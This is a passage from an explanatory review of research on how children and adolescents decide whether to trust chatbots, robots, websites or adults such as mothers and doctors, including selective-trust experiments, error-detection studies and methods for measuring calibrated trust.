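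The code can capture failures that a simple count of accepted answers would miss. A student may follow correct, relevant advice and still get the problem wrong, perhaps through an arithmetic slip. That is a failure in using the advice, which more trust wouldn't have prevented. Another student may correctly reject wrong advice but still give a wrong answer. But without a record of each student's answer before the advice, researchers can't tell from the code whether a student who "followed" ChatGPT would have reached the same answer alone.

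### Checking and guessing

None of these scores shows how the student reached a decision. Student B might have looked up every doubtful answer, sensed that some were odd, or been lucky. Luck is the easiest to assess. Someone who accepted 14 of the 20 answers at random would accept at most one wrong answer only about 1.4 per cent of the time, so B was probably not guessing. Someone who accepted 18 at random would do at least as well as A about 45 per cent of the time, so a student who couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones might get A's results.

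Researchers have to observe whether people check a chatbot's answers, because asking them afterwards is less dependable. Yazan and colleagues let participants use other sources and recorded the pages they visited with a browser extension. They also displayed the chatbot's answer automatically and asked participants which option it had chosen, so they could be fairly sure that anyone who disagreed with the answer had seen it. Some participants checked every answer and others never checked. Those who consulted another AI source tended to be more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search did not. The participants who consulted another AI source may have been more capable to begin with, so the result does not establish that a second chatbot improves accuracy.

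Yazan and colleagues describe people who always checked as under-relying on the chatbot. That is doubtful, because someone who checks a right answer and then accepts it has lost only time. Checking is better recorded separately and judged by whether it was worth the effort, which again depends on how much harm an error would do. The participants received 10 pence for each question they answered, so they had little to gain from checking. A teenager with a question about two medicines has a much better reason to check.

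### Measuring both informants on the same questions

Researchers can score a teenager's choice between a chatbot and her mother only if they know how reliable each one is. The two must also answer the same questions. If the chatbot gets algebra problems and the mother gets questions about the family's allergies, a difference in their scores may come entirely from the questions.

Asking both informants the same questions also shows where the choice between them matters. Suppose a chatbot gets 15 of 20 questions right and a mother gets 14 right. They are both right on 11, only the chatbot is right on 4, only the mother is right on 3, and both are wrong on 2. A daughter who always follows the chatbot gets 15 right. If she could tell whom to follow each time, she would get 18. Only the seven questions that exactly one of them gets right can test her selective trust, so a short quiz may contain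 almost no useful evidence about it.

Medical diagnosis provides a good example of a shared test. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The physician or AI system starts with a few sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals each finding only on request.

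In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on these cases. The system made the expected diagnosis in 83 per cent of them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians did so in 36 per cent with textbooks and online references and in 22 per cent without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

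The AI system was clearly the more reliable informant on these simulated cases, but that doesn't mean a girl with a headache should trust a chatbot over her doctor. Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, not specialist teams. MAI-DxO could also order tests and get the results, whereas a teenager's chatbot usually has only her own description. The physicians' two scores on the difficult cases show that people's reliability varies too, in this case with whether they can look things up.

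Chatbots do much worse on the practical details of voting, which matter to 18-year-olds about to vote for the first time. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports on a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides in which leading chatbots' highest error rate on basic information was 48 per cent. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google AI, found that their accuracy was improving but their answers to common voter questions were still incomplete and inconsistent. It also found that they directed people to the state's official election website less than half the time.

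Voting rules are hard for chatbots because, as ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) explains, they differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. Chatbots can do better on other political questions. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. A single score for trust in chatbots on "politics" would mix these two kinds of question.

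These voting figures measure only the chatbots, so they don't show whom a first-time voter should ask. Her father, for example, may also have the registration deadline wrong. The official website would probably be better than either, if she thinks of looking there. Political scientist Yamil Velez, speaking to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), similarly urged people to consider "what is the alternative", since few voters will spend hours researching at a county clerk's office.

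### Keeping the answer key up to date

Before they can measure reliability, researchers need a rule for scoring answers that are partly right. Nori and colleagues graded each diagnosis from 1 to 5 and counted a 4 or 5 as correct, because it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true diagnosis. A similar rule would suit answers to teenagers' health questions. An answer that paracetamol is safe at the recommended dose is true in general, but it should count as wrong if it ignores the paracetamol in a cold remedy the teenager is also taking.

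The right answer can also change. In one of Yazan and colleagues' questions, the country with the most forest per person was Suriname during the experiment, but Guyana had overtaken it by the end of November.

Chatbots change even faster, often under the same name. On the difficult medical cases, Nori and colleagues found that GPT-4o made the correct diagnosis 49.3 per cent of the time and o3 78.6 per cent. OpenAI offered both models in ChatGPT in 2025, so two teenagers who asked "ChatGPT" the same question could have consulted informants that differed greatly in reliability. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT now drew on voting information compiled with state and local election officials. An error rate measured in September might have been out of date by election day.

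Researchers can avoid part of this problem by saving a set of chatbot answers, grading them and showing the same set to every student. That way, they know the reliability of the answers students read. But a student whose trust matches the reliability of answers saved a year ago may trust the current chatbot too little.

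## Testing whether young people follow the more accurate source

A teenager deciding whether to believe her mother or ChatGPT can remember which of them was wrong last time. For more than twenty years, psychologists have tested whether children use such memories. Their experiments measure selective trust, a preference for one informant over another based on evidence about their reliability or character. Most of the children have been under 10, so researchers who study teenagers can rely on the method more safely than on the results.

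### The original experiment

In *Trust in Testimony* (2004), Koenig, Clément and Harris had three- and four-year-olds listen to one person name objects correctly and another name them wrongly, then gave them the chance to learn new names from both. Children who could consistently say which person was reliable or unreliable preferred the accurate person's new names. The others showed no preference. In *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (2005), Koenig and Harris found that four-year-olds chose to ask and believe the accurate informant, but three-year-olds did not do so reliably.

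In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) first tested 41 children aged 3 and 4 at a child-care centre in Buffalo, New York. The children watched a film in which a man puts a brush on a table between two women. One woman calls it a brush and the other calls it a plate. After four familiar objects, the experimenter asked each child which woman was not very good at answering.

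The man then brings out something the child cannot name, such as a rubber squeegee. The experimenter asks the child which woman they would like to ask about it. One woman says it is a "toma", the other says it is a "gobi", and the child chooses between the names. Each child does this for four new objects, and so makes four choices about whom to ask and four about whom to believe.

Because the new names are invented, the child can judge them only by what she knows about the two women, which makes the experiment a clean test of whether she uses past accuracy. However, neither name is right, so researchers cannot use these choices to calculate d′ or an over-reliance rate.

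Children might prefer the better informant because they look for anyone who has ever been right, avoid anyone who has ever been wrong, or compare how often each informant is wrong. Pasquini and colleagues separated these strategies by changing the women's scores. If one woman gets four names right and the other gets one, looking for someone who has been right doesn't help, because both have. If one gets three right and the other none, both have made mistakes, so avoiding anyone who has been wrong doesn't help. Four-year-olds preferred the more accurate woman in both cases, and in a second experiment where the scores were 75 and 25 per cent. Three-year-olds preferred her only if she had made no mistakes.

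In a study in the *British Journal of Developmental Psychology*, Corriveau and colleagues added a neutral informant, who was neither right nor wrong. Three-year-olds preferred the neutral informant to an inaccurate one, but did not prefer an accurate informant to the neutral one. They apparently took accuracy for granted and noticed only errors, whereas 4-year-olds considered both accuracy and errors.

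### Choosing the design

Researchers must first decide whether each child should meet one informant or two. Ronfard and Lane (2016) argue that one is closer to everyday life, because children usually hear from a single person, often one they know well, and seldom hear two people contradict each other in succession. The choice can change the result. According to Ronfard and Lane, 3- and 4-year-olds tend to keep following a single informant who has been wrong several times in a row, although children of the same age can often pick the more accurate of two.

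When a study asks a child to choose between two informants, researchers learn which one she prefers but not how much she trusts either, because she has to choose even if she would believe both. With only one informant, they can measure how often she accepts the answers. Both situations occur with chatbots. A teenager may ask only ChatGPT, or she may ask ChatGPT and then hear something different from her father.

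A researcher who uses two informants must decide how accurate to make each. If a robot is always right and a woman always wrong, a child who follows the robot may be tracking accuracy or may just like robots. Researchers can separate these explanations by reversing the roles for other children, and can measure a liking for robots directly by making both informants accurate. They also need to keep other cues equal. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* notes that children from the age of 4 also favour informants who are older, stronger, nicer or more familiar. Pasquini and colleagues therefore used women of similar age and appearance.

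Scores of 100 and 0 per cent are easy to tell apart, but real informants may differ much less. If a chatbot is right 90 per cent of the time and a mother 80 per cent, and each answers four questions, the chatbot will score higher only 44 per cent of the time. They will tie 40 per cent of the time, and the mother will score higher 16 per cent of the time. A teenager who remembers only a handful of answers could keep perfect track of which were right and still prefer the less accurate informant.

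Film ensures that every child sees the same performance. A live informant is more realistic but harder to keep consistent, and a child may feel pressure to agree with someone in the room. Di Dio and colleagues ran a live game in which a child and a partner guessed which of two boxes hid a doll, with the partner always going first. Once the child had copied the partner three times in a row, the partner began to guess wrongly, and later guessed correctly again, so the game measured how children gained, lost and regained trust.

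Finally, the number of trials limits what researchers can conclude about one child. A child who guesses will pick the accurate source on at least 3 of 4 trials 31 per cent of the time, so in a group of 20 children who were all guessing, about six would look selective. The chance of a guesser getting at least three-quarters right falls to 14 per cent with 8 trials and 2 per cent with 20. Most experiments with young children use few trials, because the children get bored, and compare the group's average with chance. Di Dio and colleagues' rule of three in a row is also easy to meet by luck. In a phase of ten trials, a child choosing boxes at random has about a 50 per cent chance of copying the partner three times in a row.

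### When one informant is a machine

Young children seem to trust an accurate machine about as much as an accurate person. In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more* (Li and Yow, 2024), 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5 watched either a robot or a woman name familiar objects. When those names were accurate, children accepted new names from the robot about as readily as from the woman.

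When the informants made errors, only the younger children treated the human and the robot differently. Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans* reports that Li and Yow divided the children at the median age of 4.58 years. Those below it accepted more information from an inaccurate woman than from an inaccurate robot, while those above it distrusted both to a similar degree. The woman copied the robot's movements to keep the comparison fair, which presumably made her slightly unusual as a human informant.

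Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, found a similar leniency towards people. They assigned 180 Chinese preschoolers, with a mean age of just over 4, to an accurate or inaccurate voice assistant, robot or human. The children trusted the machines according to their past accuracy, but they generally trusted the humans even after errors.

Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed 111 children aged 3 to 6 videos of a human and a robot. Children preferred whichever had been accurate, and when both had been accurate, they favoured the robot. They also tended to think that the unreliable human, but not the unreliable robot, did things on purpose. Dolan (2024), in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, reports that the preference shifted towards the human with age. The study did not pair an unreliable human with an unreliable robot, so it could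 not test whether children forgive people more than robots.

Other researchers have varied the topic instead of the informants' past accuracy. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022), in *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants*, ran two studies, each with 40 children aged 4 to 5 and 40 aged 7 to 8. The informants were a voice assistant and a person whom the experimenter introduced as her friend. The older children were more inclined to trust the assistant about facts and the friend about the experimenter herself. This makes sense, since a friend is likely to know things about her that a device does not. Children with and without a voice assistant at home had similar preferences.

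Slightly older children also thought highly of Google. In *Children's trust in Google's ability to answer questions* (2025), Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch asked 164 children aged 7 to 10 whether Google or a person would better answer questions about past, current and future events. Children of all ages preferred Google for questions about the past, and older children trusted it more on current events. The children doubted that either could predict the future, but still preferred Google. Many explained that it has access to a wide range of information. That is a reasonable basis for trusting Google about the past, but a much weaker one for trusting it about the future.

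### Four right answers, then four wrong ones

In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) tracked trust from one answer to the next. They had 168 children aged 4 to 7 play a word-guessing game over Zoom with a filmed partner, either a small humanoid robot or a young woman. On each of eight trials, the child saw an unfamiliar object and three possible names, heard which name the partner chose, and then chose one. The game immediately showed which choices were right. The study also had 168 adults (mean age 34) play the same game alone online.

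The partner was right on the first four trials and wrong on the last four. After each error, a third of the partners said "oops I made a mistake", another third said the same and added "I am so sorry", and the rest pointed at the player and said "ha ha I told you the wrong one". This gave Flanagan and colleagues six groups of 28 children and six groups of 28 adults.

A simple calculation gives a standard for comparison. Imagine a player who starts with a uniform prior, meaning that she considers every level of accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. The accuracy she should expect from the partner's next answer is then:

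expected accuracy = (right answers so far + 1) ÷ (all answers so far + 2)

Before the first answer, this gives 1 ÷ 2, or 0.50. After four right answers it gives 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83, and if the next four are wrong, it gives 5 ÷ 10, or 0.50 again.

| Trial | Partner's record so far | Expected accuracy | Children who followed | Adults who followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.50 | 61–62% | 80–82% |
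| 6 | 4 right, 1 wrong | 0.71 | 57–68% | 75–96% |
| 7 | 4 right, 2 wrong | 0.63 | 7–43% | 39–64% |
| 8 | 4 right, 3 wrong | 0.56 | 11–25% | 32–46% |

The ranges for trials 6 to 8 run from the lowest of the six groups to the highest. With three names to choose from, someone who ignored the partner would pick the name the partner suggested about 33 per cent of the time. The children therefore trusted a stranger from the start, and most still did after one error. After two errors, most groups of children followed the partner about as often as expected by chance.

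According to the formula, they gave up on the partner too soon. Even on trial 8, the partner's name had an expected 56 per cent chance of being right, compared with 22 per cent for each of the others. But the formula assumes that the partner's accuracy never changes, so it ignores the order of the answers. Four right answers and two wrong ones can come in 15 orders, all equally likely if accuracy is fixed, and only one of them puts all the right answers first. The children therefore had some reason to suspect that the partner's accuracy had changed.

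If she restarted her count when the errors began, she would estimate the partner's chance of being right on trial 7 as 1 ÷ 4, or 25 per cent. Each of the other names would have a 37.5 per cent chance, so she would do better to stop following the partner. The sharp fall in trust between trials 6 and 7 fits this second calculation well. A teenager faces the same problem with a chatbot, because a run of errors could be bad luck or the result of a new model under the same name.

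Participants could also use the partner's motives to judge her suggestions. A woman who gloats about giving the wrong name probably knows the right one, so her suggestion is the one to avoid. Only 2 of the 28 children with this partner followed her on trial 7, compared with 54 per cent of adults, even though the adults generally recognised the gloating partners' bad intentions. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that adults lose trust more slowly because they know that people are rarely always right or always wrong. The adults also played without an experimenter present, and may have cared less about a word game.

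Whether the partner was a robot or a human made no clear difference overall. But among 6- and 7-year-olds, the odds of following a robot that had apologised were 3.34 times the odds of following a woman who had. The plausible range was 1.09 to 10.20, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. This was one of several comparisons, and the analysis was exploratory because Flanagan and colleagues had originally planned a different one.

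Flanagan and colleagues suspect that children of this age take a person's apology as politeness but a robot's as sincere. If so, the apology misled them, because the robot that apologised later gave exactly as many wrong answers as the other partners. An apology is useful evidence of reliability only if informants who apologise are less likely to repeat the error.

Flanagan and colleagues describe a U-shaped pattern across ages, with 6- and 7-year-olds losing more trust after errors than either younger children or adults. The 6- and 7-year-olds' difference from adults was statistically clear, but the 4- and 5-year-olds did not differ reliably from either group. No one between 8 and 17 took part.

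### Doctors, other adults and chatbots

A University of Michigan study comes closer to the choices that teenagers face. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, Murugavel and Girouard asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would rather ask about their own health. Each child chose between a doctor and a "grownup", a doctor and an AI chatbot, and a "grownup" and an AI chatbot.

Children chose the doctor over the chatbot in 98 per cent of cases and over the grownup in 96 per cent. They chose the grownup over the chatbot in only 60 per cent (75 children to 50), and with a sample this size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 51 to 69 per cent. Murugavel and Girouard conclude that children prefer humans to chatbots for health questions. But expertise seems to have mattered far more than being human, since children chose the doctor over the grownup almost as often as over the chatbot.

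The children gave various reasons for choosing between the grownup and the chatbot, some about reliability and others about whom they would feel comfortable telling. Thirty-eight per cent of the explanations concerned the credibility of the source, and 29 per cent concerned beliefs about technology. Nineteen per cent mentioned the abilities and limits of people, and 19 per cent mentioned the child's relationship or comfort with a person.

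The word "grownup" can mean a stranger or a parent, and which one children have in mind probably affects their answers. Among the children in Common Sense Media's survey who would take a health question first to either "a trusted adult" or a chatbot, 86 per cent chose the adult, well above the 60 per cent in Michigan. The ages and questions differed, but the word "trusted" may account for part of the gap. An experiment comparing a chatbot with a mother should therefore say "your mother" rather than "a grownup".

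The Michigan result comes from a student conference abstract, and the group does not appear to have published a full paper by December 2026. The abstract gives no separate figures for 7- and 14-year-olds, so the combined result could hide an age difference, as it did in Li and Yow's robot experiment. *Do children really have a trust bias*, their earlier conference abstract, reported that preschoolers in general were less accepting of an inaccurate robot than of an inaccurate human. Their full article limited this finding to the younger half of the preschoolers.

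The children in Murugavel and Girouard's study also chose without seeing any answers, so their choices reflect what they already believed about doctors and chatbots. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, Sneller and Girouard-Hallam (2025) proposed a related Michigan study that would show 216 children aged 7 to 14 answers from adults, doctors and chatbots to health-related science questions. Some answers would contain fabrications, logical errors or typing mistakes. Data collection had not started when they wrote the abstract.

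### Why the results conflict

These studies give no single answer to whether children trust people or machines more, partly because the researchers set such different tasks.

| Study | Ages | Machine | Task | Main preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Yow | 3–5 | Robot | One informant, new words | Younger children forgave the human more |
| Geng and colleagues | Mean of 4 | Robot or voice assistant | One informant, new words | Trusted humans even after errors |
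| Stower and colleagues | 3–6 | Robot | Two informants, new words | Robot, if both had been accurate |
| Flanagan and colleagues | 4–7 | Robot | One partner, new words | Little difference overall |
| Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch | 4–5 and 7–8 | Voice assistant | Two informants, facts or personal matters | With age, machine for facts and human for personal matters |
| Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch | 7–10 | Google | Two informants, past, current or future events | Google |
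| Murugavel and Girouard | 7–14 | Chatbot | Two informants, own health | Doctor by far, other adults narrowly |

The type of question probably explains some of the conflict. People settle the names of objects by convention, so a child has some reason to favour a person's answer about a name, whereas a machine can look up a historical date. Neither result would justify predicting whom a child would believe about a friend's behaviour.

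Age may affect trust in different directions depending on the task. Older children may rely more than younger ones on an informant's past accuracy if they have seen it. If they haven't, they may rely more on what they have learned about that kind of informant, such as that Google has a lot of information. Older children could therefore treat a robot and a woman alike in one experiment and strongly prefer a machine in another.

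Children's trust in a machine also depends on what they are told it can do. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, showed 6- to 9-year-olds pictures of robots that differed only in colour, and described each as having different abilities. Across three studies with 287 children, the description alone changed how children judged and trusted the robots. They preferred a robot that could think and remember to one that could feel emotions for factual questions, but not in a social task. Children may therefore respond differently to a humanoid robot, a smart speaker and a chatbot even when all three give the same answer. Li and Yow collected their data in 2017 and 2018, several years before ChatGPT existed.

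Guerrero, Sebastián-Enesco and colleagues (2020), in *(In)Sensitivity to accuracy*, gave 114 primary-school children and 57 undergraduates conflicting information from two familiar sources, their teacher and the Internet. Most participants did not lose trust in a source when it was wrong about a subject they knew.

That can be rational, though it may look like a failure to learn from errors. If a pupil has heard her teacher answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, the formula above implies that one more error lowers the teacher's expected accuracy from 0.89 to 0.88. The same error from a stranger whose four previous answers were all right would lower it from 0.83 to 0.71. Experiments with strangers are therefore likely to exaggerate how much one mistake should affect a teenager's trust in a chatbot she uses every day.

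Chance may also explain some of the conflict. Geng and colleagues divided 180 children among six conditions, about 30 per condition. If each child gave a single yes-or-no answer, two groups of 30 could differ by as much as 25 percentage points by chance. Collecting several answers from each child reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

### Beyond the age of 14

Hardly any of this research covers people aged 14 to 17. Research on misinformation does little to fill the gap because it mostly concerns adults, as Ma, Sultan and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding the impact of misinformation on adolescents*. Brown and Gummerum's version of the selective-trust experiment, which The Psychologist summarises, tested adolescents but compared websites with one another.

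*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) is the one chatbot study that includes older teenagers. Pupils aged 10 to 13 and 14 to 18 built their own chatbots and reported how much they trusted them. The researchers compared these reports with a score for how well each pupil had designed the chatbot. The younger pupils trusted their chatbots more than the scores warranted, while the older pupils' trust matched the scores more closely. This would fit with calibration improving during adolescence, but the two groups also had different settings, schedules and lessons, and the researchers warn that they cannot separate the effect of age from these differences. A high design score also doesn't mean that a chatbot answers accurately, and pupils may think well of a chatbot because they made it.

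In *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) gave 102 Colombian undergraduates (mean age 19) a task much like the one in their earlier study, but with only an AI and a human guide to choose from. Each student moved a slider towards one or the other, and the software recorded how long the decision took.

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas analysed the choices and response times with a drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two limits, here "AI" and "human". The drift rate measures how fast the evidence accumulates and in which direction, and the starting point measures any initial leaning towards either limit. The average drift rate was −1.26 for factual situations, towards the AI, and 0.70 for social ones, towards the human. The starting point was 0.52, where 0.5 is neutral, so the students seem to have reacted to each situation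 instead of favouring AI or humans from the start.

"Evidence" in this model means whatever pushed a student towards one option, including habit or a stereotype. As in the earlier study, the students saw no answers from either guide, so it is unclear whether they would change their preference if the AI kept getting facts wrong.

A version for 15-year-olds would need harder material than brushes and squeegees. Researchers could show each student a chatbot and a named adult, such as a teacher, answering 20 questions on something the student has already mastered, with one informant right on 18 and the other on 12. The two would then give conflicting answers to new questions whose answers the researchers know but the student doesn't. The chatbot would be more accurate for half the students and the teacher for the other half, so that researchers could separate attention to accuracy from a liking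 for either informant. If the researchers then changed the topic from algebra to medicines, they could also test whether students wrongly assume that the informant who was more accurate about algebra will be more accurate about medicines.

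## Testing whether teenagers notice errors in an answer

Most three-year-olds know that a woman who calls a brush a plate is wrong. A teenager who asks a chatbot about antibiotics often can't be so sure whether the answer is wrong, and she will remember any error she misses as a right answer. If a chatbot gets 15 of 20 questions right, a student who recognises all five errors should, by the formula used for the word-guessing game, put the chance that its next answer is right at 73 per cent. A student who recognises only one of the errors will count 19 right answers and, reasoning equally well from an inaccurate record, put the chance at 91 per cent.

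### Choosing the errors

Researchers can plant errors in a text and see whether students notice them. Surface errors are mistakes in typing or grammar, such as "lowres" in "Paracetamol lowres a fever." Errors of meaning are false or illogical statements in correct English, such as "Paracetamol kills the virus that causes a fever."

Surface errors, such as misspellings, are easier to study because nearly every secondary-school pupil can spell common words. They are also weaker evidence of unreliability, since a pharmacist who types badly may still give good advice. Errors of meaning do more harm, but a student may miss one because she never learned the fact or because she knows it but doesn't think of it while reading. A short knowledge test after the experiment can distinguish these explanations. Closer reading helps only students who know the fact, and the others have to check another source.

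Researchers should also count how many correct statements a student marks as wrong. Otherwise, a student who marks every sentence will appear to have excellent judgement. They should observe what a student does with the answer before asking her to look for errors, because nobody warns a teenager at home that an answer contains mistakes.

### Octopuses and antibiotics

In *Trust issues*, Brown and Gummerum (2025) compared the two kinds of error in a selective-trust experiment with 375 adolescents in England. The younger group had 153 pupils aged 11 to 16 (mean 13.7) from two secondary schools. The older group had 222 students aged 16 to 20 (mean 18.0) from sixth forms and similar colleges and from the University of Warwick.

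Each participant read two pairs of web pages made for the experiment, one pair on octopus intelligence and one on antibiotic resistance. Each pair had an accurate page and an inaccurate page, which contained four typing errors in one pair and four errors of meaning in the other. After each pair, participants answered four questions on which the pages disagreed, and scored a point for every answer they took from the accurate page. Someone choosing between the pages at random would score 2 out of 4 on average. At the end, Brown and Gummerum showed participants the inaccurate pages again and asked them to click on any errors they could find.

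Older participants relied more on the accurate pages. In Brown and Gummerum's model, the younger group scored about 21 per cent lower, with a plausible range of 7 to 32 per cent (the age coefficient was −0.23 on a logarithmic scale). This gap came mainly from the pages with errors of meaning, and the groups did not differ reliably on typing errors. The contrast between the two kinds of error is uncertain, because its plausible range only narrowly excluded zero.

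Neither group did very well. On errors of meaning, the older participants averaged between 2.4 and 2.6, so they took more than a third of their answers from the inaccurate page. Their scores on typing errors, and all of the younger group's scores, were no better than chance.

Age may not explain the whole difference. Some of the older participants had been admitted to a selective university, while the younger ones came from ordinary school classes, where many pupils will never apply to one. But the younger group read slightly simpler pages, which should have narrowed the gap.

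The results were less clear when participants searched for errors. The ranges below cover both participants who were first reminded about accuracy and those who were not.

| Age group | Kind of error | Average found, out of 4 | Found none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–16 | Typing | 2.1–2.2 | 24% |
| 11–16 | Meaning | 0.8–1.2 | 45–60% |
| 16–20 | Typing | 1.6–1.7 | 35–38% |
| 16–20 | Meaning | 1.2–1.3 | 30–42% |

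The younger participants found more typing errors than the older ones, although the two groups' pages were not identical. Brown and Gummerum suggest that adolescents may overlook odd spelling because they see so much of it on social media. Both groups missed most of the errors of meaning, even when they knew there were errors to find. The scoring did not count clicks on correct text, so it may overstate how well people who clicked freely could spot errors.

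Participants who found more errors also tended to take more answers from the accurate page. In the younger group, this held for both typing errors (a correlation of 0.37) and errors of meaning (0.30). In the older group, it held for errors of meaning (0.25) but hardly at all for typing errors (0.07). Many older participants apparently noticed the misspellings but didn't trust the page less because of them, which is fairly sensible, since a misspelling is weak evidence about whether a claim about antibiotics is true. The correlations don't establish that finding errors caused the better choices, because a careful reader would do well at both.

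Brown and Gummerum adapted their method from an experiment in which Einav and colleagues gave printed web pages to 48 children aged 8 to 10. Those children avoided pages with typing errors but not pages with errors of meaning, even when they could say which page was inaccurate. The two experiments suggest that children first judge a page by how it looks and later pay more attention to its claims. Researchers would need to follow the same children as they grow up to confirm this, because the experiments used different materials and only one had participants read on a screen.

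Brown and Gummerum also asked participants how they had chosen between the pages. More than 60 per cent did not mention accuracy, even though they had just been looking for errors, and many mentioned colour, pictures or ease of reading. One claimed to have recognised a website that Brown and Gummerum had invented. People who did mention accuracy scored higher in both age groups. Participants may have partly guessed at their reasons afterwards, but someone who had cared about accuracy throughout would probably have mentioned it.

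### Reminding students about accuracy

One explanation for these results is that students can recognise errors but aren't thinking about accuracy while they read. Research on adults supports a similar explanation for why people share false news. Adults become less willing to share false headlines after judging whether some headlines are true and learning whether they were right.

Brown and Gummerum tried this exercise with 178 of their participants, who judged ten real and fake headlines before reading the web pages. The other 197 went straight to the pages. The exercise made no statistically reliable difference to selective trust in either age group or with either kind of error. This is evidence against inattention being the whole explanation. The exercise could still have a useful benefit, because the plausible range for its effect ran from a slight disadvantage to an advantage of about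 a fifth.

The participants also rated how likely they would be to share each page with friends. Brown and Gummerum's discussion contradicts their results on how the reminder affected older participants' sharing of inaccurate pages, so it would be unwise to base a lesson on this effect.

### What fluent text hides

The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Why Children Are Susceptible to Online Misinformation* (2024) observes that children are good at judging the people around them, but they read online text without its author present, and the text often looks like established fact. Young readers rely instead on what they can see. According to research that Brown and Gummerum review, many 12- and 13-year-olds judge a web page by irrelevant signs such as a copyright symbol.

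Chatbot answers lack many of these surface cues. They rarely contain spelling mistakes, and right and wrong answers have the same neat layout. The younger participants who found typing errors tended to avoid the page that contained them, but a chatbot would leave them only errors of meaning to find, and they found between 20 and 29 per cent of those. Fluent text therefore probably makes a chatbot's errors harder to notice, especially for 13-year-olds, since 18-year-olds make little use of spelling anyway.

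This is an inference from websites to chatbots. No published experiment appears to have given adolescents the same false chatbot answer with and without surface errors. The effect could be reversed for some students, because a uniform layout also removes the attractive pictures and "scientific" look that draw readers to a bad website.

Missing an error may also make people less careful about the next answer. Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024), in *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, ran two experiments with 122 children aged 4 to 7. Children who had encountered false statements gathered more evidence before judging a claim on a new topic, and they checked more when a higher proportion of the statements had been false. Teenagers would need to be tested separately, but if they respond the same way, a chatbot that makes a few obvious mistakes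 could leave them better protected than one that makes the same number of subtle ones.

### Errors in chatbots' answers

Two studies have tested how young people judge chatbots' answers, though neither measured how often they notice a plain factual error. Bakhtiari and Girouard's *Age Related Differences in Children’s Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots* describes an unfinished University of Michigan study of children aged 7 to 14. Each child reads statements from two adults, two doctors or two chatbots, says which of the pair made an error, and then chooses which should answer three more questions. With 149 of a planned 288 children tested, younger children were less likely to identify the error.

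This result is preliminary and comes from a student poster abstract, which gives no figure for the size of the age difference. The abstract also describes the mistake as grammatical. If all the mistakes were grammatical, the study tested only whether children penalise a chatbot for bad grammar, and real chatbots seldom make such mistakes.

*The Illusion of Understanding* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025) tested whether students recognise a vague answer. The researchers gave 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 six science problems each and let them ask an older version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) as many questions as they liked. Each problem came with a suggested question, either precise or vague. The pupils rated every reply for usefulness, and the researchers separately judged whether it explained the science or gave only isolated, general or circular information.

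On a three-point scale, the pupils gave one of the top two ratings to 76 per cent of the good explanations and 71 per cent of the poor ones. Their average sensitivity to the difference (d′) was 0.07, no better than chance. Pupils who rated their own knowledge of the topic more highly, or felt more positive about AI, tended to be worse at telling good explanations from poor ones.

This probably understates what the pupils noticed. Abdelghani and colleagues counted both the top and middle ratings as approval, but the middle rating described an answer as general or incomplete and not fully helpful, which accurately describes a poor explanation. A pupil who gave every good explanation a 3 and every vague one a 2 would have judged them all correctly and still appeared unable to tell them apart. Accepting a vague answer is also a different failure from accepting a false one, because a vague answer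 can be true.

The pupils' behaviour is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on the wording of a scale. Only 14 of the 63 asked any follow-up questions, 22 in total. Across 378 problems, six per pupil, they stopped after a single reply roughly 19 times out of 20. Even when they correctly rated a reply as unsatisfactory, they asked a follow-up only 32 per cent of the time. They solved about half the problems correctly, although ChatGPT could have helped them solve all of them. Some may have wanted to finish the session, but many teenagers have the same motive when they do homework.

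*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) suggests that knowing a subject helps university students notice errors in it. Computer engineering students most often reported errors in coding and technical topics. Students also caught fabricated references, which they could look up, more readily than flawed reasoning. But these reports include only the errors students noticed, so they can't show how many were missed. Computer engineering students may also report more coding errors simply because they ask more coding questions.

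### Blaming the question

A teenager who notices an error may still not blame the chatbot. For *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 Shanghai students aged 16 to 19, of whom 14 had received unsatisfactory answers. Some had found invented references when they asked for help with an essay, and others had received distorted accounts of Chinese literature and history. Many blamed how they had used the chatbot and reworded their questions. One said that after repeated wrong answers she would open a new chat and rephrase.

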